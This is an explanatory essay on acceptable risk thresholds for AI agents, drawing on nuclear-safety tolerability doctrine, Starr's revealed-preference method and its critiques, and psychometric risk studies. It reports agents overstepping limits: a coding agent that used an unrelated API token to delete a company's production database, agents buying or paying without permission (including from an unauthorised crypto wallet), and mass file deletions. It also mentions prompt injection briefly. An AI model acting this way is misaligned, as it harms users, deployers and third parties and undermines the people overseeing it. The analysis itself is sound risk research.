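# Setting acceptable risk thresholds for AI agents that act on behalf of users

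## What does it mean for an agent's risk to be acceptable?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands or making purchases, to carry out a user's request. An agent can book and pay for a hotel, for example, where a chatbot might only recommend one. People and companies now use agents for many kinds of work, including writing and running software, answering email, shopping and managing files, and an agent can do harm in any of these jobs. Since every agent makes mistakes, someone has to decide how much harm is too much. Safety regulators faced the same problem with nuclear power stations and other industrial plants long before agents existed, and much of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from them.

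### A booking and the people around it

For Travel Weekly's *AGENTIC AI TURNS SEARCHES TO SALES*, a reporter who was already logged in to Southwest Airlines' website asked the agent in Comet, the AI company Perplexity's web browser, to book a particular flight. The agent picked the fare class, entered the reporter's personal details, stopped for a check because the reporter had asked it to, and then paid with the credit card stored in the reporter's loyalty account. Southwest's confirmation email arrived moments later.

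If the agent can also read and send the traveller's email, which it would need to do to find the dates of a meeting or warn a hotel of a late arrival, it can make more kinds of mistake. In Morgan Lewis' *AI Concierge Services* (2026), a law firm's blog post, a traveller asks for a quiet oceanfront hotel in Naples and gets a non-refundable room in Naples, Florida, while the flight goes to Rome. Misreading a request is only one way to go wrong. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report for an early web-browsing agent, sorts the dangers by origin: the user may ask for something harmful, the model may make a mistake, or a website may contain planted text that steers the agent away from what the user wanted (prompt injection).

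An agent that books travel can harm four groups: the user, the deployer, identifiable third parties, and the public at large. The user is the person the agent acts for, here the traveller who pays for the wrong room. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to use, such as a travel site that offers it to customers, while the developer is the company that builds the model or agent. A deployer may have to cover refunds, disputed card payments and regulators' inquiries. Third parties are anyone else the agent's actions can harm. Some are identifiable, like a friend whose passport scan the agent sends to the wrong hotel. Others are members of the public who could not be identified in advance. For example, if ten thousand copies of an agent each reserve three refundable rooms and cancel two at the last minute, other travellers find the town full without knowing why.

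Small real cases are easy to find. InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти зливають особисті дані та купують без дозволу* (2026), a Ukrainian news item on agents that leak data and buy without permission, describes an entrepreneur whose agent mixed up the names of two chats and posted his bank statement to the whole company. It also describes a shopper who wanted only to look for a replacement swimsuit, but whose agent ordered one without the usual confirmation. More may be at stake when agents access bank accounts. *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* (Bonk, 2026) reports that sources at several banks described agents acting independently of their users' instructions.

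### Risk, expected harm and thresholds

In everyday speech, "risk" can mean how likely a harm is or how bad it would be. *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), a guide for the public from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives the example of a racehorse heading for a high fence. A spectator who calls the jump risky may mean that a fall would be nasty, even if they think it quite unlikely. HSE uses the word for chance and consequence together. In the same sense, the risk of an agent's action is the set of harms it could cause, each with its probability and severity.

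Expected harm compresses that set into one number. Multiply the severity of each possible harm by its probability and add up the results:

H = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

In an invented example, an agent booking a trip has a 1 in 100 chance of booking a wrong, non-refundable room at 400 dollars, which adds 4 dollars of expected harm. It has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sending a private document to a stranger, a harm that the people involved would pay 3,000 dollars to avoid, which adds 3 dollars. It also has a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing 20,000 dollars from the traveller's account, which adds 20 cents. The total expected harm is 7.20 dollars per trip. This figure is useful for comparing two agents, but a very rare catastrophe barely changes it, and calculating it requires putting a price on harms that have no obvious price. It also doesn't show who bears the harm. If the private document belongs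 to a friend, 3 of the 7.20 dollars fall on that friend, who didn't ask for the trip.

Real probabilities are hard to find. Before release, OpenAI ran Operator without its safeguards on 100 tasks resembling those it expected from users, and found 13 errors. A user could have undone eight of them within minutes. The other five were harder to reverse or possibly severe: an email to the wrong person, two bulk removals of email labels, a reminder to take medication on the wrong date, and a wrong item in a food order. The model is now almost two years old, and with a sample this small, five cases are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2 to 11 percent. An error rate alone also does not give the expected harm, because it counts the food order and the medication reminder equally, although only the medication error could put someone in hospital.

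A risk threshold is a stated level of risk above which an agent may not be deployed, or may not act without further safeguards. OpenAI set both kinds of threshold for Operator. The company graded its models on four large-scale dangers, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and allowed deployment only at a grade of "medium" or below. For single actions, it considered how severe the harm could be and how easily someone could reverse it. Operator had to ask before it completed a purchase or sent an email, and it was supposed to refuse bank transactions. The two kinds of threshold are largely unrelated, since an agent could earn the lowest grade on all four dangers and still send one in twenty emails to the wrong person. An agent may also fail to keep to a stated threshold. In February 2025, a reporter writing in the NZ Herald was using Operator to look for cheap eggs when it bought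 some without asking, which OpenAI conceded fell short of its safeguards.

### Acceptable or only tolerable

In 1986, Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk. The resulting guide distinguishes acceptable risks from tolerable ones. A risk is acceptable if we are prepared to take it "pretty well as it is". HSE gives death by lightning, which has about a one in ten million chance of happening to a person each year, as an example of a risk that people treat as negligible. A risk is tolerable if we live with it for certain benefits, trust that someone is controlling it properly, and expect to reduce it further as soon as we can.

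The distinction yields three tests, separated by two thresholds. The regulator refuses any risk above the upper threshold, whatever the benefit. Below the lower threshold, nobody need take further precautions. Between the two, whoever creates the risk must keep reducing it until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", taking into account the benefits of the activity and the cost of each further reduction.

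Agents fit this scheme fairly well. A traveller who prefers the window can accept an agent that sometimes picks an aisle seat. Booking a non-refundable room in the wrong city belongs in the middle band: she may tolerate a small chance of it because the agent saves her an evening, but she will expect that chance to shrink. An agent free to move her life savings unsupervised probably belongs above the upper line, where OpenAI put bank transactions in 2025. A risk in the middle band stops being tolerable once there is a safeguard that is easy to add, even if the agent and the level of risk have not changed.

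### Risks come with benefits attached

A traveller deciding whether to accept a 1 percent chance of the wrong hotel is choosing among courses of action. She can spend an evening on booking sites, call a human travel adviser, have an agent prepare the booking and leave the payment to her, or have an agent do everything. Each option has its own benefits and ways of going wrong, and people booking late at night make mistakes too. In *Acceptable Risk*, Fischhoff (1994) argued that nobody should judge a technology's risks apart from its benefits. He was arguing against the idea of "de minimis" risk, which holds that some risks are small enough to disregard.

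If Fischhoff is right, no single figure can define acceptable risk for agents in general. An error rate that is acceptable for an agent rebooking a stranded family at midnight is too high for one that requires access to a whole mailbox to tidy its folders. HSE's lower line conflicts with this view less than it seems to, because it determines only whether a risk needs more precautions. It doesn't determine whether the activity is worthwhile, and even a tiny risk isn't worth taking if the activity has no benefit.

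An agent can also be given more or less autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, treats autonomy, meaning how far an agent's designers let it act without the user, as a decision separate from the agent's capability. It describes five roles for the user, from an operator who directs all the work to an observer who only watches. The same model can be used in all five arrangements, but the risk and the time saved differ greatly between them. It therefore makes sense to judge the risk of a model together with its tools, permissions and degree of supervision, rather than of the model alone.

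### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company whose software manages reservations, payments and customer records for rental businesses, mostly car rental firms. On Friday 24 April 2026 (the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*), a coding agent deleted the company's production database, which held all those live records. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, and its cloud provider, Railway, both published accounts within days.

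According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes, when it ran into a mismatch of login credentials. It searched for an API token, a string of characters that lets a program send commands to an online service, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. The agent used the token to send Railway a single command to delete a storage volume, which held the live data. Railway's system required no confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agreed that nobody had told the agent to delete a database.

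The backups seemed to be gone too, because Railway kept them in the same volume, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people came to collect their cars from rental firms that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Crane announced on Sunday that the data had been recovered, and that Railway's chief executive said his staff had restored the backups within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. Railway had separate disaster copies at another site. The lasting loss was a weekend of emergency work and some trust. That was partly luck, because for more than 30 hours Crane did not know that a usable copy existed.

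Crane then asked the agent to explain itself and published its reply as a confession. The agent listed the rules it had broken and blamed the deletion on a guess that the command would affect only staging. A language model's later account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what caused that behaviour, but one of the listed rules shows a gap in the safeguards. It forbade destructive "git commands", which are commands to the tool programmers use to track changes to code. As worded, it did not cover a deletion order to a cloud provider. Railway's protection had a similar gap. Its dashboard held every deletion for 48 hours so that customers could undo it, but the older programming interface that the agent used deleted at once. Railway extended the delay to that interface within days, which suggests that the precaution had been practicable all along and that, by HSE's middle test, the risk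 was too high before the agent ever ran.

PocketOS was both user and deployer, and it had agreed to a lot by choosing the agent, giving it safety rules and letting it work where it could read the company's files. But it had not knowingly given the agent the power to delete live data. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, and he wrote that he would never have stored it if he had known what else it could do. He blamed Railway for giving every token full powers. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but admitted that the setup process did not make the right choice obvious. The rental firms had agreed to depend on PocketOS, and their customers had agreed only to rent a car. By Crane's account, the firms had no idea that any of this could happen.

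Crane told ABC News afterwards that he would go on using AI every day, so the benefits still outweighed the danger for him. His attitude matches HSE's description of a tolerated risk almost exactly, except that tolerating a risk also includes confidence that someone has it under control. "I thought we were protected," he said, but the safeguards he had relied on did not cover the case.

### How much harm, and with whose agreement

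Later incidents help separate two problems that occurred together at PocketOS, the size of the harm and the lack of permission. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported a case of large-scale harm in September, when another coding agent, Claude Code, was said to have deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Permission can be missing even when almost nothing is lost. Grigera Naón (2026), in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, described an internal OpenAI model whose task in June was to update a cryptocurrency trading app. When it failed to get free tokens for a test, it paid the fees from a wallet it had no authorization to use. The tokens had little real-world value, so a threshold based only on expected harm would have allowed the payment. Conversely, a traveller who gives an agent 5,000 dollars to plan a surprise holiday however it chooses faces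 a much larger expected loss, but she has fully agreed to that risk.

Setting a threshold for agents therefore means deciding how much expected harm, and of what kinds, an agent may cause in return for what it does, and whose agreement counts. HSE held that the people who have to bear the risk should make the final judgement, with the best technical advice available, and Fischhoff likewise wanted the views of everyone who may be exposed. In the example of the traveller and her hotel, only she bears the risk, and the agent can ask her. At PocketOS, the people bearing the risk would have included every rental firm on the system and all of their customers, none of whom had heard of the agent.

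## Can past behaviour show how much risk people accept?

HSE wanted the people who bear a risk to judge it, but no regulator can ask everyone who might rent a car. An alternative is to infer what risks people accept from the risks they already run. Economists call this revealed preference. In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr applied it to technology in "Social Benefit versus Technological Risk", a paper in the journal *Science*. He wanted criteria that a government could use when deciding on large systems such as nuclear power stations, and thought accident statistics might supply them.

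Starr's best-known result is that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater when they choose them than when they don't. If results like that held for every technology, a developer could set a threshold for an AI agent fairly easily by estimating the agent's benefit, deciding whether its users had chosen the risk, and reading the acceptable level off a chart.

### How Starr measured risk and benefit

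Starr explicitly assumed that national accident records were good enough to show consistent patterns in the deaths that technology causes, and that the preferences behind those patterns were lasting enough to predict from. He also relied on the view that society arrives by trial and error at an "essentially optimum" balance between the risks and benefits of each activity, as Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein summarise it in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*. For example, manufacturers and governments respond to car deaths with better brakes, driving tests and speed limits until making cars safer no longer seems worthwhile. On this view, the deaths that remain show how much risk people accept.

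Starr measured risk in deaths per hour of exposure. If a million people each ski for 100 hours a year and 50 of them die, that is 50 deaths in 100 million hours, or one per two million hours. An hourly rate lets us compare skiing, which takes up a few days a year, with the electricity supply, which people are exposed to all the time.

Benefit was harder to measure. Starr expressed it in dollars per person per year. For voluntary activities, he used the amount that the average participant spent. For involuntary ones, he estimated how much the activity added to a person's income. He counted an activity as voluntary when people judge it by their own values and can adjust how much of it they do, as skiers can, and as involuntary when a government agency or some other body sets the terms for them.

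He then plotted risk against benefit on logarithmic scales, where equal steps along an axis multiply the quantity by the same factor. If risk R rises as a fixed power of benefit B (R = kBⁿ), the points lie on a straight line with slope n.

From this chart and another for miners' wages, Starr concluded that the risk people accept rises with roughly the third power of the benefit, so they will accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit. The line for voluntary activities lay about three powers of ten above the line for involuntary ones, which gave him the ratio of 1,000. He also suggested that people use the risk of disease as a psychological yardstick for other dangers. About one American in a hundred died each year, mostly of disease, which comes to roughly one death per million hours of life. Starr found that the risk per hour of driving had fallen as more people took it up, and had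 levelled off slightly below the rate for disease once nearly everyone travelled by car. Even the risk of the Vietnam War, as seen by society as a whole, was not very different from the risk of disease.

### The same data, analysed again

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, repeated Starr's calculations using Starr's data and could not confirm most of his numbers. For miners, Starr had compared accident rates with the whole hourly wage, but a miner would earn something even in a perfectly safe mine. Otway and Cohen estimated that basic pay at about 2.00 dollars an hour in 1967, subtracted it, and treated the rest as payment for danger. The relation between risk and pay then became roughly linear.

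Two invented mines illustrate why. One pays 3 dollars an hour and the other pays 4, and the second has about 2.4 times the accident rate of the first. In both, 2 dollars of the wage is ordinary pay and the rest is payment for danger. The whole wage is only a third higher at the second mine, so risk has to grow with the third power of the wage to be 2.4 times as high. But the payment for danger doubles from 1 dollar to 2, so risk grows roughly in proportion to that payment.

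The correction is itself rough. Otway and Cohen cited handbooks of wage administration in which job hazards account for at most a tenth of total pay. At the 4-dollar mine, danger would account for no more than 40 cents. They also noted that large coal mines generally paid more than small ones but had fewer accidents, the reverse of Starr's pattern. Connolly and Mazur added other kinds of mining and other American states to the data and saw no justification for inferring any relationship between pay and accidents.

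On the main chart, an exponent of 1.8 fitted the voluntary activities better than 3. The involuntary line rested on four points: driving, commercial flying, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so that point's position on the benefit axis was arbitrary. Otway and Cohen fitted a curve of about the sixth power through the other three points. Many people would also call driving and flying voluntary, at least in part, and moving them to the voluntary list would leave electric power as the only usable point on the involuntary line.

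The exponents matter because a constant ratio of 1,000 requires parallel lines. If voluntary and involuntary risk both rise with the cube of benefit, the benefit cancels out when we divide one by the other, and the ratio is the same everywhere. With exponents of 1.8 and 6 it does not cancel:

voluntary risk ÷ involuntary risk = c × B¹·⁸ ÷ B⁶ = c ÷ B⁴·²

Here c is a constant, so the ratio shrinks as the benefit grows. The table below uses an invented starting point, a ratio of 1,000 for activities worth 500 dollars a year. Risks are shown as multiples of the involuntary risk at that point.

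| Yearly benefit per person | Voluntary risk (power of 1.8) | Involuntary risk (power of 6) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 dollars | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 dollars | 3,500 | 64 | 54 |
| 2,000 dollars | 12,100 | 4,100 | 3 |
| 2,600 dollars | 19,400 | 19,800 | 1 |
| 4,000 dollars | 42,200 | 262,000 | 0.16 |

Doubling the benefit cuts the ratio of accepted voluntary risk to accepted imposed risk from 1,000 to 54. The lines cross at about 2,600 dollars, and at 4,000 dollars people would appear to accept six times more risk from activities imposed on them than from activities they chose. The same chart can therefore be used to support a ratio of 1,000, 50 or less than 1, depending on the benefit level selected.

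The exponents 1.8 and 6 are uncertain. Otway and Cohen themselves warned that so few points do not justify fitted curves, and that moving a single point can change a curve greatly. They gave electricity as an example. Starr had estimated its benefit at about 1,000 dollars a person, almost a quarter of national income per head, because he reasoned that national income goes with energy use and that electricity took 35 percent of American energy. Otway and Cohen instead used the output of the whole electricity, gas and sanitary services industry, which was only about 100 dollars a person.

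The larger figure estimates what people would lose without electricity, and the smaller one is closer to what they pay for it, so neither is simply wrong. But under a cube law, a tenfold difference in benefit means a thousandfold difference in acceptable risk. If electricity is 1,000 times safer than a voluntary activity worth 1,000 dollars, it is only as safe as one worth 100 dollars. The choice of how to measure the benefit can therefore create or remove a gap as large as the one Starr attributed to free choice.

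The disease yardstick has a different weakness, because much else changed while driving spread. Otway and Cohen pointed out that Americans' disposable income, after inflation, rose about fourfold while participation in car travel rose about sevenfold. More people may have driven because more could afford a car. The curve could reflect either falling risk or rising income. Starr never claimed to have shown that falling risk caused the growth, and Otway and Cohen did not claim that income did.

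Later work supports the direction of Starr's results better than his numbers. Otway and Cohen accepted that personal control and the chance to avoid exposure play an important part in what risks people tolerate. Slovic and colleagues report that surveys support his claim that people tolerate more risk from activities they see as highly beneficial. To set a threshold, though, a developer needs to know how much more risk people will tolerate.

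### When a choice does not reveal a preference

A larger data set might settle the exponents, but it would not show whether the people in it had accepted the risks they ran. People act on the risk they perceive, and accident records contain only the actual risk. Kunreuther (1982), in *Risk*, reported that fewer than 20 percent of people in private cars in the United States wore seat belts, although all cars had them. Laboratory studies suggested that people thought an accident so unlikely that they didn't have to worry about it. In one survey, people were most likely to wear belts if somebody else had asked them to. If we instead treated the figure as a revealed preference, it would imply that most Americans placed almost no value on surviving a crash, since fastening a belt takes almost no effort.

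People also take risks for reasons that have little to do with safety, such as prestige, and may hardly think about the physical danger. The money they spend is not a reliable guide to how much danger they accept either. In *Note on Starr's analysis*, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg treated the value of an activity as its cost in money plus the price a person puts on its risk, and he saw no evident reason why the two should rise together. Suppose two people each value a hobby at 500 dollars a year. One pays 400 dollars and accepts danger she prices at 100 dollars, while the other pays 100 dollars and accepts danger she prices at 400 dollars. The bigger spender takes the smaller risk, contrary to Starr's pattern. Lederberg added that some people enjoy the thrill, so for them the danger is part of the benefit.

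A further difficulty is that people can choose only from what is on offer. In *Safety at Any Price?* (1977), the economist Walter Oi argued that people can reach any level of perceived injury risk by choosing suitable activities and goods. This is plausible for someone deciding whether to ski, but less so for someone buying a lawnmower. According to Kunreuther, about 75,000 people a year came into contact with the moving blades of power mowers, and the industry objected to a proposed safety standard that would have added $35 to the price. If no shop stocks the safer mower, a customer who would gladly have paid the extra $35 may still buy the ordinary one, so her purchase shows only that she prefers it to having no mower.

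Starr also had to assume that old preferences would persist, which Otway and Cohen doubted because technology itself was changing society so quickly. Even if preferences are stable, people may decide differently once they have better information. Slovic and colleagues also report that survey respondents consider the current risk of most activities too high, which would be odd if trial and error had produced an optimum.

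The best defence of the method is that real choices have consequences for the people making them. A worker who takes a dangerous job for extra pay may get hurt, and one who turns it down goes without the money. Someone filling in a questionnaire faces neither consequence and can ask for perfect safety without giving anything up. Otway and Cohen criticised the method but called it an obvious advantage that revealed preferences come from actual decisions. People are also sometimes better informed than the seat-belt figures suggest. Oi cited a University of Michigan study in which workers' rankings of risky industries closely matched rankings based on official injury rates. Still, a worker can know that logging is more dangerous than office work without knowing whether it is five or fifty times more dangerous, and a numerical threshold depends on the size of that difference.

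Starr was more careful than many who cited him. He called his results "interesting points" and warned that a method based on history cannot distinguish what is best for society from what is traditionally acceptable. Otway and Cohen worried mainly about later readers, who seemed to treat his equations almost as laws of human behaviour.

### The value of a statistical life

Economists still use the part of Starr's method that dealt with wages. They compare pay in jobs that differ in danger, adjust for skill and other influences, and estimate how much extra pay comes with a small extra risk of death. Dividing the extra pay by the extra risk gives the value of a statistical life.

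Suppose one job carries an additional 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year and pays 1,000 dollars a year more than a similar, safer job. Ten thousand workers in the dangerous job together receive an extra 10 million dollars a year, and on average one of them dies from the added risk, so the value of a statistical life is 10 million dollars. This figure is a rate of exchange between money and small risks, not a sum for which any worker has agreed to die. Regulators can use it to judge whether a precaution is worth its cost. At 10 million dollars, a precaution that costs 4 million for each death it prevents is worthwhile. Oi described an analysis of an American standard for coke ovens that put its cost at more than 50 million dollars for each life saved. The analyst opposed the standard because the same money could have saved many more lives on the roads.

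Wage studies avoid some of the objections to Starr. The benefit is extra pay, so economists don't have to guess what something like electricity is worth. They compare similar jobs, which removes basic pay from the comparison and so corrects the main fault in the miners' chart. A large sample of jobs also supports a curve much better than three points do.

Estimates based on wages also assume that workers know the risks and could take a safer job. *Risk within Reason* lists inadequate information among the problems that cripple markets as a way of responding to risk. The results also vary. Among the early estimates that Oi collected, Thaler and Rosen valued a life at 160,000 to 260,000 dollars in 1970s money, while Robert Smith, using slightly different data, found values of up to 1.5 million. Some variation is expected because people differ. Oi pointed out that people who take the riskiest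 jobs are likely to be those who value their own lives least, so a figure taken from them will be too low for most other people.

Applying a value of life inferred from one activity to another can also mislead. Oi described a University of Sussex study that took the value of life implied by coal mining safety programmes and applied it to nuclear power. By that standard, nuclear plants with one explosion every three years would have matched the mines' safety record. Few people would accept such plants, and Oi thought society demands much more safety when one accident can strike a whole community.

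Wage studies are least informative about harm to outsiders. A logger's wage reflects the danger to the logger, but not the danger to people on the road below, who have no part in negotiating it. Oi accepted that an airline and its customers could not be left to decide between themselves how much noise a supersonic jet makes. For public programmes, *Measuring the Monetary Value of Lifesaving Programs* sets out a wider measure, the sum of what all affected people would be willing to pay, including for the safety of people they care about. That sum might cover third parties, but wages alone are not enough to calculate it.

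For most agents, a value of a statistical life would be of limited use in any case, because harms such as a deleted database or a bank statement sent to the wrong chat are rarely fatal. There is also no obvious labour market in which people are paid more to accept the risk of having their private documents exposed.

### What the adoption of agents could reveal

Many people already let agents write their software and buy things for them. Turning that behaviour into a risk threshold would first require an accident record, as Starr's method did. Starr could count deaths, whereas nobody keeps a comparable count of agents' wrong bookings and deleted files, or of the tasks that went well. The PocketOS deletion is public because the company's founder wrote about it, but another company might restore its files and tell no one. OpenAI's trial of Operator gives an error rate, but only for one model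 on 100 tasks. Developers also replace their models often, so this year's adoption figures may reflect people's attitudes to a product with quite different risks from next year's.

The benefit of an agent is as uncertain as the benefit of electricity. A subscriber might pay 20 dollars a month, or 240 dollars a year, for an agent that saves her an hour a week. If she values that hour at 30 dollars, the benefit is 1,560 dollars a year, or 6.5 times what she pays. Under Starr's cube law, measuring the benefit by the value of her time instead of by her payment would make about 275 times as much risk acceptable.

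Her subscription also shows little unless she knows what could go wrong. Crane didn't know what the token in his files could do, so his original decision to use the agent can't show that he accepted the risk of a deletion. His decision to keep using AI afterwards is better evidence, but he may have been comparing AI with no AI, and might have preferred a safer agent at a higher price. An employee whose company picks the agent for her may not have made even that comparison.

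A narrower decision would be more informative. Suppose a shopping agent prompts its user to approve each purchase before it pays. Answering takes her ten seconds, which she values at 5 cents. Without the prompt, the chance of a wrong, non-refundable $400 purchase rises by 1 in 10,000, which adds 4 cents of expected loss. If she switches the prompt off, she gains an average of 1 cent per purchase, and we could reasonably infer that she accepts the added risk.

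Developers can observe how often users change settings like this one, but what those changes show about acceptable risk depends on what the user believes. If she thinks the added chance is one in a million, she believes she is accepting an expected loss of 0.04 cents to save 5 cents, and her choice doesn't show whether she would accept the real risk. The 400 dollars must also be her own. If the agent is spending her employer's money, or a friend's, the same choice shows only how much risk she is willing to take on their behalf.

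## Which features of a risk, besides its size, change what people accept?

If a developer can't tell why a user switched off her agent's purchase prompt, the developer can ask her. In 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein, Read and Combs used a questionnaire to ask people about the risks of technology in general, where Starr had used accident records. Researchers call what people say they accept "expressed preferences".

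A questionnaire can also cover features of a risk that accident records leave out. Starr had sorted activities only by whether people choose them. The 1978 study covered nine features, including how new a risk is, whether people can avoid it through their own skill, and how much it frightens them.

### How many times safer?

The 76 participants came from the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, and included members' husbands. They judged 30 activities and technologies, such as swimming, smoking, surgery, handguns and nuclear power. Some rated the risk of dying from each one, and others rated its benefit to society. Each person gave the lowest item a 10 and scaled the rest in proportion, so a 20 meant twice the risk or benefit of the lowest item.

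All participants then judged whether the present risk of each activity was acceptable. If they thought it was too high, they wrote down how many times safer the activity would have to be, and if they thought it was lower than necessary, how many times riskier it could be. The instructions defined an acceptable risk as one where more safety would not justify its drawbacks, and reserved "too high" for risks that called for serious action, such as a new law. The researchers told participants that the task was "difficult, if not impossible", but compared it to voting on nuclear power or highway safety, where people also have to decide without all the facts.

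The acceptable level then comes from a division:

acceptable risk = perceived risk ÷ adjustment factor

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with new participants. The perceived risk of motor vehicles was 50, and people who had rated risks wanted driving to be 7.9 times safer on average, so the acceptable level was 50 ÷ 7.9, or 6.3. For pesticides, the perceived risk was 31 and the factor was 0.7, so the acceptable level was about 44, which means that people would have accepted more risk than they thought there was.

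The factors are geometric means, which reduce the effect of extreme answers. If one person calls a risk acceptable (a factor of 1) and another wants it 100 times lower, the ordinary average is about 50, but the geometric mean is 10 (the square root of 1 × 100).

The result for cars is hard to take literally. Each person gave 10 to the least risky activity on the list, so an acceptable level of 6.3 would require driving to be safer than anything else on it, including food colouring. Few drivers would vote for a law that strict. The scores may still show which activities people want made safer, but a regulator could not derive a numerical threshold from them.

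In the 1978 study, half of the judgements were that an activity should be safer, 40 percent that its risk was about right, and 10 percent that it could be riskier. Perceived risk had little to do with perceived benefit, but acceptable risk rose with it. The correlation between acceptable risk and benefit was 0.42 among people who had rated risks and 0.31 among those who had rated benefits, so benefit accounted for about 18 and 10 percent of the variation. Starr was therefore right that people tolerate more risk for more benefit, at least in this group, but most of the differences between activities had some other source.

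### The nine features

Participants also rated each activity from 1 to 7 on nine scales. The table shows what 1 and 7 mean on each scale, along with Fox-Glassman and Weber's average ratings for skiing and nuclear power.

| Feature | A rating of 1 means | A rating of 7 means | Skiing | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness | people choose the risk | people don't choose it | 1.6 | 5.1 |
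| Delay | harm comes at once | harm comes later | 2.1 | 4.4 |
| Knowledge among those exposed | they know the risk precisely | they don't know it | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Scientific knowledge | science knows the risk precisely | science doesn't know it | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Controllability | skill and care can't prevent harm | skill and care can prevent it | 5.1 | 2.2 |
| Newness | new | old and familiar | 6.1 | 3.7 |
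| Catastrophic potential | kills one person at a time | kills many at once | 2.5 | 6.0 |
| Dread | people can think about it calmly | people dread it at gut level | 2.2 | 5.3 |
| Severity | a mishap is certain not to kill | a mishap is certain to kill | 3.8 | 5.7 |

Many of these ratings are correlated. For example, people tend to think that new risks are also poorly understood, so those two scales carry much of the same information. Factor analysis summarizes the nine scales in a few combined ones. Using the average ratings of the 30 activities, it finds the weighted sum of the nine features that captures as much of the difference between activities as possible. It then finds a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining difference as possible.

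A feature's loading is its correlation with one of these sums, and the square of the loading is the share of the feature's variation that the sum explains. In 1978, for instance, voluntariness had a loading of 0.89 on the factor that researchers now call unknown risk. Since 0.89² is 0.79, activities' scores for unknown risk account for 79 percent of the variation in how voluntary people think the activities are.

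Two factors accounted for most of the variation in the 1978 ratings. Unknown risk, which combines newness, delay, poor understanding and lack of choice, accounted for 59 percent. Dread risk, which combines catastrophic potential, fatal outcomes and gut fear, accounted for another 21 percent. Fischhoff and his co-authors originally called these factors "technological risk" and "severity". The two overlapped, and gut fear had a slightly higher loading on unknown risk (0.67) than on dread risk (0.60). Later studies with more hazards and more features separated them more clearly.

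Researchers can plot any hazard by its scores on the two factors. In a larger set of hazards that Slovic and colleagues describe, power mowers and bicycles scored low on both. Microwave ovens and antibiotics were unknown but not dreaded, commercial aviation and large dams were dreaded but well known, and nuclear reactors and DNA technology were both dreaded and unknown. Dread risk mattered most for what people wanted done. The higher a hazard's dread score, the riskier people judged it, the more they wanted the risk reduced, and the stricter the regulation they favoured.

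### Why choice lost its central place

Starr attributed the gap between skiing and electric power to choice, but skiers also know the danger, have lived with it for a long time and can reduce it by skiing carefully. Slovic and colleagues report that people who rate a hazard as voluntary also tend to rate it as controllable and well known. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's data, the correlation between choice and control was 0.80. Involuntary activities also tended to be newer (0.71) and less familiar to the people exposed to them (0.64). If people accept more risk from skiing than from a power station, any of these features could be the reason, or several together.

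Voluntariness was also a poor predictor of how risky people thought an activity was. When Slovic and colleagues analysed ratings from 95 laypeople, its correlation with perceived risk across the 30 activities was −0.05, compared with 0.68 for dread and 0.71 for severity. This is limited evidence against Starr, because he was concerned with how much risk people accept, not how much they perceive. Smokers choose to smoke, for example, but most people would still call smoking dangerous. However, Slovic and colleagues conclude from studies of expressed preferences that acceptance depends on familiarity, control, catastrophic potential, knowledge and fairness as well as choice.

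To separate the effects of choice and control, researchers would need risks that have one without the other. Slovic and colleagues suggested writing descriptions of hazards in which each feature varies independently, asking people to judge every description, and calculating how much each feature affects their judgments. They worried that some combinations might not exist in real life and would be hard to judge. With AI agents, real cases of choice without control, and the reverse, are easy to find. Crane, for example, chose to use a coding agent but had no chance to stop it from deleting his data. An office worker who never wanted an agent may be able to undo its edits to a shared document with one click.

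### The study repeated in 2013

Fox-Glassman and Weber collected their data in August 2013 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They kept the 30 activities and nearly all of the original wording. They dropped eight of the 83 participants, who had clearly not read the instructions. Of the rest, 33 rated risks and 42 rated benefits. These participants were more varied than the League's members, but also leaned towards the Democrats.

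People ranked the activities in nearly the same order as 35 years earlier, with a correlation between the old and new rankings of 0.83 for risk and 0.91 for benefit. Two factors again summarised the nine features, and together accounted for 84 percent of the variation. Unknown risk accounted for 47 percent and dread risk for 37 percent, a more equal split than before. Control had moved from the unknown risk factor to the dread risk factor, and voluntariness was split almost evenly between the two.

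Ratings of individual technologies had also changed. Nuclear power was an outlier on both factors in 1978, but by 2013 it ranked only tenth for unknown risk, though it was still highly dreaded. Commercial aviation became less dreaded as its accident record improved. Vaccination rose on both factors even though vaccines had become safer. Participants thought that scientists understood the risks of vaccines well but that recipients did not, and this gap was wider than for any other item. AI agents are new, so ratings of how unknown their risks are could quickly become too high or too low.

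In the new data, benefit and acceptable risk were no longer reliably correlated. The correlation was −0.19 among people who had rated risks and −0.12 among those who had rated benefits. People also no longer wanted larger risk reductions for the activities they thought riskiest. Handguns had the highest perceived risk, at 77, but the average participant thought this risk was about right.

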